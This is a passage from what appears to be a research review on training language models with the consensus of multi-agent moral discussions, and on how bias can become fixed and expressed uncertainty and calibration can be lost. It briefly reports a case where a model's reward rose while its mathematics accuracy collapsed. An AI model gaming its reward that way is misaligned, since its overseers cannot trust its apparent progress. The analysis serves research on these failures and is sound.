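Models can also give the same verdicts as people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, pairs of leading models gave the same ethical verdict 91.2% of the time, and most models' verdicts were close to the human majority's, but the models cited moral grounds in different proportions from people. A model that does well on a test of verdicts alone may therefore not have learned human moral judgment, and it might disagree with people on an unfamiliar case.

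### How a shared bias could become fixed

A bias can become fixed only if the biased answer wins the vote. That answer then becomes the consensus label, training makes it more common, and the next group starts out closer to it. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), a study of moral discussion, provides a concrete case for tracing these steps.

The researchers tested six models on classic dilemmas about harming one person to help others. Each model first rated how acceptable the harmful action was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Then two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to reach a consensus. Finally, each copy gave another rating in private.

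In groups, all six models gave higher ratings to direct harm, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others. Their ratings of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch with the same result, did not change significantly. The table, calculated from the study's estimates, shows how much being in a group multiplied a model's odds of giving a higher rating.

| Model | Odds of a higher rating in a group |
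|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | × 5.2 |
| Qwen3 | × 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | × 2.2 |
| QwQ | × 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | × 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | × 1.8 (significant only in groups of three) |

In the paper's sample discussion, an enemy doctor plans to perform fatal experiments on one of two children and lets their parent choose which. If the parent refuses, the doctor will take both. The first agent rates handing over one child at 2. The next three ratings are 3, 4 and 5, and the ratings then stay at 5. Each agent praises the previous response and adds to it, and neither argues for a lower rating.

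Much of what the agents add is about the parent's desperation and the need for empathy. These are good reasons not to blame the parent, but they don't show that the action is acceptable. The agents seem to have gone from excusing the parent to approving of the action, and none of them pointed this out.

The higher ratings may be better. Groups of people also become more utilitarian when they discuss such dilemmas, and a utilitarian might think the models were too cautious on their own. The experiment can't settle this. The discussion moved every model in the same direction, which matters for training because adding more groups would not cancel the shift.

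For direct harm, being in a group multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8 on average. As a rough calculation, suppose a model working alone approves of an action in 45% of its responses. The same shift would raise this to about 60%, so the more likely consensus label would change from "unacceptable" to "acceptable", with nothing in the label to show that the discussion made the difference.

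If the developer trains the model on that label, and training multiplies the odds of the labeled answer by 7.4, as in the earlier example of drift, the model's approval when it works alone rises from 45% to 86%. If the developer had instead used the label that separate answers were more likely to produce, the same training would have lowered it to 10%. Copies of the trained model start the next discussion at 86%, and another shift of the same size during that discussion takes them to about 92%.

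Keshmirian and colleagues did not train any models, and no known study has followed a moral bias through all of these steps. The complete chain is an inference, but there is evidence for most of its parts:

- **A shared bias can win the vote.** In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), discussions about investments settled on recommendations that favored the United States. When GPT-3.5 judged chatbot responses, the groups strongly favored its own.
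- **Training can strengthen a wrong majority.** Two further studies add to the earlier examples of collapse. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), nearly all of a small model's labels for a set of competition problems were wrong. The majority's share of the answers still approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as its average reward rose.

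*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof by Ren and colleagues (2024) that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's initial biases. The proof assumes that models learn from the examples in their prompts roughly as an ideal statistical reasoner would, and real training may work differently.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) provides the main evidence that a model's leanings don't always become stronger when it learns from its own writing. The paper gave models one of seven traits, such as mystical optimism or a dislike of humanity, and repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' outputs. The traits usually faded or stayed about the same.

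The exception was continual DPO, in which the same model goes through repeated cycles of preference training. Traits reliably grew stronger there, but not when each cycle started from a fresh model. This is worrying for consensus training because DPO was the most successful version of MACA on average. Samanta and colleagues describe their method as a "positive feedback loop", in which better reasoning leads to better discussions and better training data. This loop is useful in mathematics if the majority is usually right, but it could also strengthen a moral bias. A developer repeating the process could reduce the risk by starting each cycle from the original model, although the labels would still reflect any bias in the group that produced them.

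### Whether mixing different models would solve the problem

Each of Keshmirian's groups consisted of copies of one model, so one possible remedy is to use models from different developers. If one model leans toward utilitarianism and another toward duty-based ethics, their biases might cancel out in the vote.

Mixed groups do help with some tasks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among different models identified correct scientific reasoning better than reward models trained for that purpose. The models unanimously gave an answer that differed from the answer key in only six cases, and two of those answers were correct but formatted differently. The other four were errors that came from conventions or assumptions all the models had learned, such as reporting a quantity of heat per mole, so no method based on agreement could have detected them.

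Russo and colleagues found that mixing models helped somewhat on moral questions too. They measured the gap between the share of people who approved of an action and the share of model responses that did. The average gap was 25 percentage points for the best single models and 22 points for a mix of all the models. On the dilemmas that divided people most evenly, it was about 34 points for GPT models and 30 for the mix. If people split 50–50, a gap of 30 points means that the mix's responses split 80–20, which makes an open question look nearly settled.

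Using different companies' models doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models from different providers were about as correlated as models from the same provider when they judged other models' responses. Combining leading commercial models with openly available ones worked best. In *SLMJury* (2026), the top judges made mostly the same mistakes when deciding whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-model juries scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best model alone.

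A developer could try to choose models whose errors differ, but identifying them requires an answer key. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer key, so the developer could only choose models that disagree. Disagreement makes it less likely that the models all share a bias, but it doesn't show that their biases are equally strong in opposite directions, as they would need to be to cancel out.

The most direct test is *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, by Todorov, Müller and colleagues. Groups of five models, each from a different developer (Grok, Qwen, Llama, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek), discussed 1,000 dilemmas based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare.

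The models were unanimous on 36.4% of the dilemmas before discussion and on 94.7% after at most five rounds. The researchers then estimated how much each feature, such as a person's age, changed the models' choices, and compared this with its effect on people's choices. A difference of 0 would mean the feature affected both equally.

| Feature | Difference from people before discussion | Difference after discussion |
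|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | 0.030 | 0.368 |
| Number of lives | 0.064 | 0.258 |
| Whether pedestrians obeyed the law | 0.758 | 0.995 |
| Age | 0.341 | 0.280 |
| Gender | 0.112 | 0.005 |
| Average of all nine features | 0.209 | 0.315 |

Before discussion, the models preferred saving humans over animals about as strongly as people did. Afterwards, the groups came close to following a rule of always saving humans. Discussion brought the models closer to people's preferences only on age and gender.

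Part of the change may come from how the researchers counted. The first figure uses all five models' separate votes, while the second uses one decision per group. If four of the five models always wanted to save the humans, 80% of the separate votes but 100% of the majority decisions would favor humans, even without discussion. Persuasion also seems to have played a role, since Qwen's own average difference from people rose from 0.111 to 0.320 and the five models ended up with nearly identical preferences.

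These results show that models from five developers can reach almost complete agreement without their biases canceling out. They don't prove that discussion made the groups' ethics worse, because matching the average human preference doesn't make a moral judgment right. The labels omit the more moderate preferences whether the discussion or the counting removed them, so the cause makes little difference to a developer who trains on the labels.

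## How expressed uncertainty is lost

A model trained on consensus labels could still show that a moral question is open by giving different answers when asked twice, stating that it is only 60% sure, or calling the case close. The training can remove any or all of these signs, so a developer who checks only one may miss the loss of the others.

### Four signs of doubt

Suppose that before training, a model leans slightly toward keeping the dying man's secret.

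| Sign of doubt | What it looks like on the nurse's question | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation across repeated answers | Of 100 responses, 60 recommend keeping the secret and 40 recommend telling the family | Anyone who asks many times |
| Probability of each answer | The model gives "keep it" a probability of 0.6 | Anyone with access to the model's probabilities |
| Stated confidence | "I am about 60% sure" | Every user |
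| Hedged wording | "This is a close call", or a refusal to choose | Every user |

Variation among responses is closely related to probability, because the share of responses that give an answer is an estimate of that answer's probability. But if an operator sets the software to always pick the most probable token, every user gets the same response even though the probabilities haven't changed. Written reasoning can also hide doubt. After three paragraphs in favor of secrecy, the model may give "keep it" a probability of 0.99 as the next words, even though another attempt could have started with the family's side and ended with "tell them".

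A model's stated confidence can differ from the probabilities it assigns to its answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that the stated confidence of models trained to follow instructions can match accuracy better than their probabilities do, although it is often too high. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) uses DPO to bring a model's stated confidence closer to its probabilities, without checking either against the truth.

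A model can express doubt in its reasoning and still give an unqualified verdict, so a program that reads only the verdict would miss the doubt. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on high-stakes dilemmas. In one, a character must decide whether to debit a customer's account without consent to save a woman's job. A Qwen model reasoned that "maybe the answer is no", added that the character might see the debit as a necessary evil, and then answered "No".

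### What the vote and the transcripts leave out

The label "keep it" doesn't show that the nurse's agents were split 3–2 in round 1. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* expresses this mathematically: a preference pair built from a majority vote gives the winning side a probability of 1. More votes make the label depend less on chance, but a wrong answer that wins by a large margin still looks reliable.

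The missing vote share would have been informative. In *RESTRAIN* (2025), the chance that the majority answer was correct fell almost linearly as its number of votes fell. But a developer can't read the share as the probability of being right unless answers with 60% of the vote, for example, are right 60% of the time, as *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) explains. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that vote shares were often too low on trivia and grade-school mathematics and too high on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They also depended on which agents could read one another's answers. Vote shares may be too high on moral dilemmas as well, since agents can have the same slant just as they can have the same misconception.

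When a program pools agents' confidence, it can discard the confidence of those who disagree with the majority. *Refine and Align* (2025), a system for answering questions about images, calculates the group's confidence by averaging only the agents that support the winning answer. If all five agents had been 90% confident in round 1, the group's confidence in "keep it" would be 90%, even though two of them were 90% confident in the opposite.

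The agents' stated confidence may be uninformative even before discussion. In *The Cost of Consensus*, ten copies of a small model rated their confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. Before they had read anything from one another, 79–96% of the ratings were exactly 100, depending on the model. Discussion had little room to raise these ratings, but it made them less useful. The table compares agents that discussed difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds with agents that revised their answers alone. The "gap" is how many points more confident the agents were when right than when wrong.

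| Model | Discussion: confidence, accuracy | Gap | Revising alone: confidence, accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 95.1, 59.9 | 1.4 | 93.5, 62.2 | 4.2 |
| Ministral | 98.9, 59.0 | 0.5 | 98.2, 63.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama | 84.7, 43.8 | 1.5 | 85.9, 42.4 | 3.1 |

On hard arithmetic, the Ministral agents were 98.1% confident after discussion and right 14.4% of the time.

Training only on final responses removes more of the expressed uncertainty, because the agents disagree least at that point. By round 3, all five responses about the nurse recommend secrecy. The two arguments for telling the family are in round 1, which the simplest recipe leaves out of the training data. The reward in *Learning to Negotiate* has a similar effect, since it is zero when two agents agree to disagree.

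Even a sensible-looking filter can remove expressed uncertainty from the training data. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a small Gemma model to state its confidence accurately. The model answered each question ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid training on wrong answers, the filter kept only questions on which the most common answer was correct. This removed the low-confidence examples, and the training failed. Keeping only dilemmas on which the agents end up agreeing would probably have a similar effect, because the model would be trained on few doubtful answers.

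### What training does to the signs that remain

Training with a majority reward concentrates probability on the majority answer, as in the earlier calculation where a 60/40 split became 92/8 after one round. Zhang and colleagues prove that under such a reward, the probability of the model's most likely response approaches 1 with training, whether or not it is correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) notes that sampling more responses per question makes the vote more reliable but also strengthens the push toward the majority.

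Samanta and colleagues consider this concentration a goal. They argue that a good model should keep giving the same answer even when its settings encourage variety. After training with MACA, copies of Qwen-2B reached unanimity on 43.4% of grade-school word problems, up from 13.4%. Part of this gain came from a drop in unreadable answers, from 13.8% to 0.6%. But accuracy also rose, and the trained models were more likely to find the correct answer at least once in 20 attempts, so the extra agreement in mathematics did not come at the expense of correct answers. On the nurse's question, a developer would see the same rise in agreement but could not check accuracy or whether any of the 20 attempts was correct.

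Whether stated confidence changes depends partly on whether the reward takes it into account. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, analyze rewards for a model that gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. One of them is

reward for a correct answer = 1 − (1 − c)²

reward for a wrong answer = −c²

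If the model is right with probability p and states confidence c, its average reward is p² − (p − c)². This is highest when the model is right as often as possible and its stated confidence equals p. The usual reward, for correctness alone, gives the model no reason to state its confidence accurately. Tan and colleagues place that reward at the overconfident end of their range.

Their analysis assumes that every question has well-defined correct answers. If a developer used consensus labels instead, p would be the chance of matching the group. Suppose the group settles on secrecy in 95% of cases like the nurse's. A model that recommends secrecy but states 60% confidence, because the case is close, would earn (0.95 − 0.6)² ≈ 0.12 less reward on average than one that states 95%. Training would teach it to state 95%. That would accurately forecast the group's verdict, but the nurse would probably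 read it as the chance that keeping the secret is right.

Hedged wording is the sign of uncertainty most likely to survive supervised training, because the model imitates the agents' phrases along with their verdicts. If most responses start by calling the case difficult, the trained model will do so too. But it could call every case difficult while giving the same verdict 99% of the time, which would make the phrase a poor sign of uncertainty.

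### Calibration after training on agreement

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts responses into bands by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each band, and averages the differences. If a model gives 90% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right, the error is 20 points. Another measure, AUROC, measures only whether correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses both, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

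No published study seems to report the calibration error of a single model before and after training on the consensus of a discussion. Evidence from related kinds of training is mixed.

Yang and colleagues tracked a Qwen model's confidence, calculated from its token probabilities, while it trained on competition problems. Confidence rose until about step 100 and then leveled off. Rising confidence isn't a problem if accuracy rises equally fast, but their AIME run, described earlier, showed that agreement can rise faster than accuracy.

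*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes a more direct method, which rewards a model only for being confident in its token choices. Accuracy improved on five benchmarks. The paper concedes that the model can be confidently wrong, but calls it "well-calibrated overall" because its confidence correlates with accuracy. A poorly calibrated model can show the same correlation. For example, a model that is wrong half the time, and states 99% confidence when it is right and 95% when it is wrong, has a perfect AUROC but is badly overconfident.

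Models trained with an answer key can also become overconfident. According to *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), overconfidence is a structural consequence of reinforcement learning that rewards whole responses for being correct. But using a key avoids training the model to be certain of the group's mistakes.

There is also evidence that developers can preserve calibration if they train for it. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* used a model's agreement with itself on 5,000 questions to set confidence targets, then applied reinforcement learning on 10,000 difficult questions, and the stated confidence was well calibrated. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) used the share of ten answers that were correct as the confidence target. On a science test that the models had not trained on, calibration error fell by 71% for a Llama model and 33% for a Qwen model. In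 *Test-time Calibration Learning*, accuracy improved during training and confidence moved closer to it.

These results are encouraging for mathematics and science, where researchers can check the targets. As *Position* (2026) points out, a model can't work out its own accuracy without an external source of truth. On a moral dilemma, a developer could measure calibration only against the group's label or a survey of opinion.

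Adjusting a model's confidence to match voted labels can make its calibration worse without anyone noticing. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) demonstrates this with a small artificial dataset. In one cluster of cases, 70% belong to one class and 30% to another, but the voted label is always the larger class. The researchers trained a simple network on the voted labels, then adjusted its confidence with a standard method that used the same labels. The adjustment reduced calibration error measured against the votes from 3.25% to 1.11%, but increased error measured against the true split from 6.26% to 9.64%.

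A language model is far more complicated, but the same arithmetic applies. If the agents split 3–2 on each of 100 dilemmas, a model that always gives the majority's answer with 99% confidence is almost perfectly calibrated against the labels. It is 39 points too confident when measured against the vote shares, since only 60% of the agents chose that answer.

### A controlled test with moral arguments

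The closest controlled evidence on moral questions comes from *Consistency Is Not Validity*, which Marius De Kuthy Meurers, Aaron Parisi and Bernd Bohnet of Google DeepMind published in October 2026. They trained a version of Gemma with about 4 billion effective parameters to argue moral dilemmas, and the model judged which of its own arguments were better.

This is self-judging rather than group consensus, since no agents discuss the dilemma and there is no majority verdict to match. But the training signal comes from a model instead of an answer key, and the questions are real dilemmas. The researchers also tested the same model for signs of doubt before and after training, which no study of consensus training appears to have done.

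The dilemmas come from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger Gemma model extracted 185 conflicts between two duties. A logic program then checked that a person could fulfill either duty but not both, and 156 conflicts passed. This check is meant to exclude compromises like Agent D's idea that the nurse should urge the patient to contact his son. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics of duty. It wrote eight arguments for each combination of dilemma and viewpoint and compared each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. A preference that changed with the order counted as a tie, and the arguments that did best earned the highest reward.

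The researchers then used three outside benchmarks. The last column gives the untrained model's results with four carefully chosen examples in its prompt. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Before training | After training | Untrained, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options swap places (ambiguous cases) | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Recognizes that a case is ambiguous | 16.0 | 19.1 | 22.1 |
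| Gives indirect advice | 25.5 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party that is | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | not comparable |

The trained model was more decisive. It stuck to its verdict more often and gave much more direct advice, but its judgment did not improve. In almost half the conflicts, it still agreed with whichever side told the story. It also accepted users' assumptions slightly more often and did a little worse on the fables, the only one of these tests with clearly correct answers.

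The researchers suggest that both changes may occur because a model rewarded for reaching verdicts needs premises, and those in the prompt are the easiest to use. If so, a nurse who writes that the family deserves the truth might get a firm recommendation to tell them. A colleague who describes the same case as a matter of the patient's trust might get an equally firm recommendation to keep quiet, and neither would see any sign of the other answer.

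However, the model recognized ambiguity slightly more often after training, so it had not simply stopped noticing moral conflict. Its use of "must" and "should" increased sharply, but "can", "may" and "might" also became 12–27% more common under four of the five viewpoints and fell by 13% under the Kantian one. The researchers call the new style decisive rather than dogmatic. Longer answers probably explain part of these increases. The average answer grew from 780 to 1,078 words, and adjusting for length removes about three-quarters of the increase in "must" and "should". Words that concede a point, such as "although" and "even if", became rarer, so counting only "may" and "might" would have given the misleading impression that the model had become more cautious.

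It is also unclear how much of the decisiveness came from self-judging. The training prompt called for a "clear, principled, and justified recommendation" based strictly on the assigned viewpoint, so the model was producing firm answers from the start of training. Four examples in the prompt made the untrained model's answers even firmer.

The scores for indirect advice and framing depend on which model does the scoring. When a larger Gemma model rescored the same responses, indirect advice still fell, from 11.2% to 0.6%, and acceptance of the user's framing still rose, from 54.3% to 58.6%. But the levels differed so much from the original scores that only the direction of the changes deserves much trust. The study used one small model and ran each version of the training once, although two variants of the method produced the same broad pattern.

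The trained model's stability in one task didn't carry over to comparing pairs of arguments written by people. Its preference changed with the arguments' order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training.

### The case for a firm answer

One could argue that the drop in indirect advice is an improvement. The nurse has to respond somehow when the family asks, and even staying silent keeps the secret. A response that only lists the considerations on both sides doesn't help her decide. Some hedging is evasion, because nobody can blame a model or its developer for advice the model never gave. If a model's verdict changes when two options are listed in the opposite order, that change is noise rather than a sign of humility.

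Variation between answers is a particularly poor way to tell a user about doubt, since a nurse who asks once and gets "tell them" has no idea that the next nurse would get "keep it". Too much hedging is also a failing. Lee and colleagues point out that "ambiguous" is an uninformative answer when a case is clear. In the DeepMind study, the examples that made the untrained model so direct also led it to call 32 of 587 clear cases irresolvable, compared with five without the examples and three after training.

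However, the evidence suggests that models are more often too firm than too hesitant. Lee and colleagues described characters with particular values and asked models whether each character would find an action acceptable. When a character felt torn but gave one value priority, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek 3.1 each gave the right answer at least 95% of the time. When the character held both values equally, so that the right answer was "ambiguous", they gave it 24%, 51% and 12% of the time, respectively. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a training method that makes models even firmer would address hesitancy, which is the smaller problem.

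The defense also overlooks that a model can recommend an action and still say how close the decision was. It could advise the nurse to keep the secret tonight and urge the patient to contact his son, and add that it is a close call. Knowing this gives her more reason to consult a colleague first and to prefer the option she can reverse, since she can still tell the family tomorrow but can't take it back once she has told them. So usefulness is a good reason to train a model to make recommendations, but not to train it to hide how close the decisions were.

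### What the doubt is about

Even if the trained model still expresses uncertainty, its answers may not make clear what is uncertain. A 3–2 vote on the nurse's question could have several causes.

The agents might be unsure about the facts, such as whether the son would come or whether the family will find out anyway, as E assumed. More information would help, so the best response may be to ask the nurse a question. Ordinary calibration makes sense only for this kind of doubt, because someone could later check what happened.

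They might agree on the facts but not know which moral theory is right. The nurse should keep the secret if a promise to a patient is binding regardless of the consequences, but perhaps not if only the consequences matter. More detail about the family won't settle this. A cautious adviser could look for an option that is acceptable under both theories, which is why D's suggestion is attractive. The DeepMind training excluded this kind of doubt because the prompt specified which theory to use.

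A group might also be split without anyone in it being unsure. After careful thought, three experienced nurses could be certain that the secret should stay with the patient, and two equally certain that it shouldn't. A model that reports "60% sure" would express a doubt that none of them has. It would be more accurate to tell the user that thoughtful people disagree, and why. The model could strongly favor one side and still report the disagreement.

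A saved vote share wouldn't separate these cases, since it would be 0.6 in all of them. The agents' reasons might.

Agreement among judges also doesn't show that a question has a definite answer, because judges can agree that it is ambiguous. When Lee and colleagues had three people check their cases, including the characters who were evenly torn, their average agreement was 0.985 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The intended answer for those characters was "ambiguous", and agreement that high suggests that the three people usually chose it. A group of models could reach the same consensus about the nurse, but only if "ambiguous" is one of the permitted answers.

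## Ways to keep disagreement in the training data

A developer can keep a group's disagreement by changing the label, the choice of questions, the text the model imitates, the number of models or the aim of the training. Researchers developed most of these methods for disagreement among people and have rarely applied them to discussions among language models.

### Training on vote shares

The smallest change is to replace the label "keep it" with the vote shares, such as 60% "keep it" and 40% "tell them". The usual loss for such a target is cross-entropy:

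loss = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

Here pₖ is the share of votes for answer k, and qₖ is the probability the model gives it. For the first vote on the nurse's question, the loss is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), where q is the model's probability of "keep it". A consensus label sets the shares to 1 and 0, which leaves only −log q.

| Model's probability of "keep it" | Loss with vote shares | Loss with the consensus label |
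|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 90% | 0.984 | 0.105 |
| 99% | 1.848 | 0.010 |

Suppose 60% of the models choose the same answer. If the training target is the vote shares, the loss is lowest when the trained model gives that answer a probability of 60%, and it rises steeply as the model becomes certain. The loss keeps falling until the probability reaches 100% if the target is the consensus label instead.

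*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label by training small classifiers, not models that write text. It used three tasks on which human annotators disagree: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and classifying ambiguous photographs. Training on vote shares brought the classifiers' probabilities closer to the annotators' votes on all three. The paper reports an average improvement of 32%, but its detailed results show that figure only for the photographs, with 13% for the sentence pairs and 16% for politeness. Accuracy rose on the sentence pairs and was otherwise unchanged.

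Language models can learn vote shares too. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained four models on the answers that different groups of Americans gave to 3,229 survey questions. On a separate set of questions, the average distance between the smallest model's answers and people's fell from 0.173 to 0.106. Giving every option the same probability scores 0.178, so the model was barely better than that before this training. Two samples of the same people differ by about 0.031.

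A model can learn the vote shares without their appearing in the loss. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) drew one vote at random for each item, used it as an ordinary label, and drew again on the next pass through the data. They prove that this has the same effect on average as training on the shares. With either method, the average gradient for an answer is proportional to the difference between the model's probability and the vote share, so it is zero when the two are equal. In their tests on photographs, calibration error was about 1.9% with either method and 7.0% with majority labels. When only five votes per photograph were available, drawing votes worked slightly better than using the shares directly.

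The simplest recipe, from Subramaniam and colleagues, keeps only the responses that match the consensus label. A system that trains on whole responses can easily drop this filter. The nurse's question would then contribute three first-round responses for secrecy and two for telling the family. Imitating all five would train the model toward a 60/40 split, though each response would still be one-sided.

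### Which votes to use

Since the nurse's agents were unanimous by round 3, only their independent first votes record the disagreement. But first votes also include careless mistakes that discussion might correct, and they leave out ideas that come up later, such as D's suggestion in round 2. Saving both the first and final votes adds almost no overhead and shows which disagreements survived the discussion.

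If the agents are copies of the model being trained, the model would learn little from their first votes. On average, the vote shares equal the model's existing probabilities, so p − q is zero. Training on these votes would avoid the drift toward the majority, but it would also leave the model's biases unchanged. In mathematics, it would lose much of the benefit of consensus training, because a model that is right 60% of the time would be trained to stay at 60%.

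A 60/40 vote among models doesn't measure human opinion or justify 60% confidence in a moral claim. Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, their vote shares are the correct target, not an estimate of a hidden right answer. That is plausible for politeness, which depends on how people take a remark, but it doesn't apply when five language models disagree about a dying man's secret.

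The models' votes are also a poor substitute for people's. Russo and colleagues found that on the dilemmas that divided people most, even the best models often defaulted to one verdict, usually "acceptable". They then added values to the prompts, drawing them at random according to how often people had mentioned them in dilemmas on the same topic. This improved the match with people's judgments by 64%, but it required human data. A developer who has only the models' votes should present them only as a record of how the models split.

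### Dropping split questions or reporting the split

In mathematics, there is a good case for leaving out questions on which the agents disagree. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) compares several lines of reasoning from the same model and reports that answers with little agreement were typically wrong 40–70% of the time, compared with less than 15% for unanimous ones. It therefore favors abstaining or checking further when agreement is low.

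On moral questions, the same filter would leave only the clear cases. This is better than training on a 3–2 majority as if it were unanimous, since no label would push the model toward one side of a disputed question. But users would still ask about dilemmas, and the training data would contain only the firm style of answer that suits clear cases.

A milder option is to keep the split questions and give them less weight. *SP^2DPO* (2026) suggests multiplying the strength of a preference pair by e^(−λu), where u measures disagreement between ratings and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, a disagreement of 1 would cut the strength to 37% of its original value. The paper offers this as an optional safeguard and doesn't test it thoroughly. Reducing the weight would slow the model's drift toward the majority on contested questions, but the model would still learn nothing about why they are contested.

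The alternative is to train the model to tell the user that opinions are divided. A developer could adapt the method in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), which measures how much a model's answers to a question vary, assigns one of five confidence levels, generates sentences that express that level and fine-tunes the model on them. The training data had 40 sentences for each of 200 factual questions. For moral questions, the first vote could set the level instead.

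If the training response to every split question is "I can't answer that", the model learns to refuse anything that looks like a dilemma. "Five models discussed this and split 3–2" is true of the training question but would be false if the model repeated it for a new question that no group had discussed. A more useful response would make a recommendation and explain that people may disagree about whether the son's chance to say goodbye outweighs his father's wishes.

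To write such a response, the developer needs the agents' reasons as well as their votes. *DiscoUQ* (2026), a method for estimating the uncertainty of a group of agents, also analyzes what the agents disagree about instead of only counting votes. The dataset should also include questions on which the agents were unanimous, with plain answers, or the model could learn to describe every question as closely contested.

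### Training on the strongest case for each side

*Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?* presents DEBATunE, an early method for training a model on both sides of a controversy. Ming Li and colleagues at the University of Maryland collected 710 controversial topics, such as whether organ donation should be mandatory, and set 80 of them aside for testing. GPT-3.5 wrote five short arguments for each side of every topic.

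Two copies of GPT-3.5 then debated an argument, one defending it and the other attacking it, without having to agree. After two rounds, the defender used the whole debate to write a final statement. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to produce that statement from the topic, the side and the argument. The standard version used three arguments per side, for a total of 3,780 statements across the 630 training topics.

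GPT-4 tested the model by estimating how much of each response supported each side, without being shown which side the user had requested. A response passed if all of it supported the requested side. The table shows the percentage that passed.

| Model | For the proposal | Against the proposal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, an ordinary chatbot | 90.0 | 79.6 | 84.8 |
| Trained on the same topics without debate | 94.6 | 81.3 | 87.9 |
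| Trained after one round of debate | 95.4 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| Trained after two rounds of debate | 95.8 | 97.9 | 96.9 |

Debate helped almost only when models had to argue against a proposal. Ordinary models tended to drift back toward supporting the proposal, or toward a safe middle position. When asked to oppose mandatory organ donation on religious grounds, Vicuna still tried to persuade the user that donation was good. A third round of debate didn't help further.

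People also checked 100 responses from each model and approved 87 of DEBATunE's and 40 of Vicuna's. These figures exaggerate the difference in failure rates, because the sample included every response that GPT-4 had marked as a failure. Judging by the pass rates, GPT-4 had failed about 15 of DEBATunE's 480 responses and 73 of Vicuna's.

DEBATunE shows that a single model can learn to argue well for opposing views, including ones it would otherwise soften. But the user has to choose a side first. The study didn't test what the model says when a nurse asks what to do without choosing a side. Its scoring also penalizes any response that considers the other side.

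In that situation, a developer could write one training response that includes both statements and then a recommendation. The first round of the nurse's discussion would provide both statements, since A, B and C argued for secrecy and D and E argued for telling the family.

### Keeping several models

Another option is to keep the group of models instead of distilling it into one. Subramaniam's separately trained agents stayed more varied than a single model did, but an operator would have to run all of them for every question, which distillation was meant to avoid.

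As a compromise, developers can share most of the model and separate only the last part, which takes less compute. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, includes a design with a shared network and 106 small output layers, one for each annotator who had labeled at least 50 posts. Each layer learns only from its own annotator's labels, so minority views aren't averaged with the majority's. This works for a short list of labels but would be harder to apply to written advice.

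Keeping several models also doesn't guarantee that their disagreement reaches the user, because combining their answers can remove it. In Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system, one model combines the answers of others trained on the writings of different communities. When Suh and colleagues tested it on survey questions, it picked the most popular answer more often than ordinary prompting did. But its distance from the full distribution of human answers was 0.285, much worse than the 0.178 for giving every option the same probability. They suggest that the combining model is partly responsible, since models trained as assistants tend to put most of their probability on one option.

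### Three forms of pluralism

All these methods need a clear aim, because "representing disagreement" can mean different things. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings and names the first after the "Overton window", the range of views that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

| Form | What the model would do for the nurse | Main difficulties |
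|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Present all the reasonable answers in one response | Deciding what is reasonable, and avoiding false balance between strong and weak views |
| Steerable pluralism | Answer from a perspective she requests, such as a particular ethical theory | Deciding which perspectives to allow, and avoiding stereotypes of them |
| Distributional pluralism | Recommend secrecy as often as a chosen population would | Choosing the population, and avoiding common but harmful views |

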